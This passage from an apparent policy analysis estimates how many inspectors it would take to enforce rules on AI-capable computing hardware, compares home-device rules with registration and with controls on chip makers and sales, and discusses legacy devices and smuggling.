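The figure of more than 700 comes from Scher and colleagues, who also count 97 declared chemical-weapons production facilities. Their owners have verifiably destroyed most of these facilities. Where there are thousands of sites, inspectors reach only a small share each year. Chemical inspectors visit about one industrial site in 20, and American firearms inspectors visit about one licensee in 14.

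For an AI rule, the calculation is

inspectors = sites × visits per site per year × inspector-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year.

Suppose an inspector spends 150 days a year in the field. A home visit takes half a day, including travel, and a large collection takes two people two days.

| Rule | Sites | Inspectors for yearly visits | Inspectors if they visit one site in ten each year |
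|---|---|---|---|
| Collections above 16 H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 670 | 67 |
| Every Level 2 device | 0.7 million | 2,300 | 230 |
| Every Level 4 device | 28 million | 93,000 | 9,300 |

The device rules also cover data centres, so they would need most of the first row's inspectors as well. Yearly visits at Level 4 would take 40,000 inspectors with the low estimate of sites and 160,000 with the high estimate. The smallest figure for yearly visits, 670 inspectors, may be too low. IAEA inspectors average about 11 visits a year each, partly because they travel in teams and analyse what they find. At that pace, the collection rule would need about 2,300 inspectors.

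A Level 2 device rule therefore looks expensive but possible, since the number of inspectors it would need is within the range of a medium-sized national agency. A Level 4 rule would be far larger in scale than anything arms-control bodies have attempted. Visiting one site in ten each year would require 2.8 million inspections, about 300 times as many as American firearms inspectors carry out.

The legal problem is at least as serious as the staffing problem. Firearms inspectors in the United States may enter a dealer's premises once a year without a warrant, because the dealer accepted this as a condition of the licence. People at home have not agreed to any such condition, and since a Supreme Court decision in 1967, even housing inspectors have needed a warrant if the occupant refuses to let them in.

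Registration without inspections would cost much less. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires owners to register drones heavier than 250 grams, and hobbyists pay $5 for three years. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it later that year. A Level 4 register would cover about 27 million households worldwide. If a fifth of them are American, the US would have more than five times as many registered households as registered drones.

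Unlike a drone, which has to leave the house to be useful, a graphics card stays inside a closed case where other people can't see it. A register of graphics cards would therefore probably list the careful owners and miss the few people it was meant to find, unless shops reported sales themselves.

### Makers instead of owners

Regulating sales would involve far fewer organisations. Nvidia and AMD design almost all gaming graphics processors, and a few companies make the other devices at Level 4. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold.

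Monitoring designed for data-centre chips could miss gaming cards. Scher and colleagues suggest recognising AI chips partly by their high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. But they also expect governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If that threshold applied to each purchase, someone could buy four RTX 5090s at once without being recorded, but not five. With cards that only just meet Level 4, a buyer would reach the threshold at 20. The records would therefore include cafés, laboratories and stockpilers, but almost no individual gamers.

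Aarne and Petrie propose a lighter version, in which distributors would occasionally have to show that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary consumers. IAPS recommends that American exporters check buyers more strictly and that manufacturers withdraw warranties and support from gaming cards used in data centres. None of these measures requires anyone to enter a home.

People do evade sales controls, though. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that restricted Nvidia AI chips were still reaching China through universities and intermediaries in South-East Asia. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes the US export-control agency as severely under-resourced. Estimated profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the agency's annual enforcement budget. Gaming cards are cheaper than those chips, and shops sell far more of them, so a complete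 record of who has them is unlikely.

Makers could also change the cards. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on devices that can run any software or have fast network links, to encourage makers to build more devices like game consoles. Past limits on gaming cards have had mixed results. In 2021 Nvidia added a limiter to the RTX 3060 to discourage cryptocurrency miners, then accidentally released software that disabled it. By mid-2022 outside programmers had defeated the limiter on most of the affected cards. A limit built into the chip, like the half-speed arithmetic on Nvidia's gaming cards, is harder to remove.

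A rule on new sales cannot cover the 52 million consumer devices already at Level 4. Scher and colleagues reject a sales-only rule for data-centre chips for this reason. Even if old chips become a small share of the total, there may still be enough to train a dangerous model.

The gap would close slowly for consumer devices. If people buy about 22 million new Level 4 devices a year and few older ones go out of use, new devices would outnumber the exempt ones after about 2.4 years. If the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it would by then be only a fourteenth of what it was at the start. A government that expects to need sales records would have to start keeping them several years before home devices become dangerous, while the case for exempting their owners is still strong.
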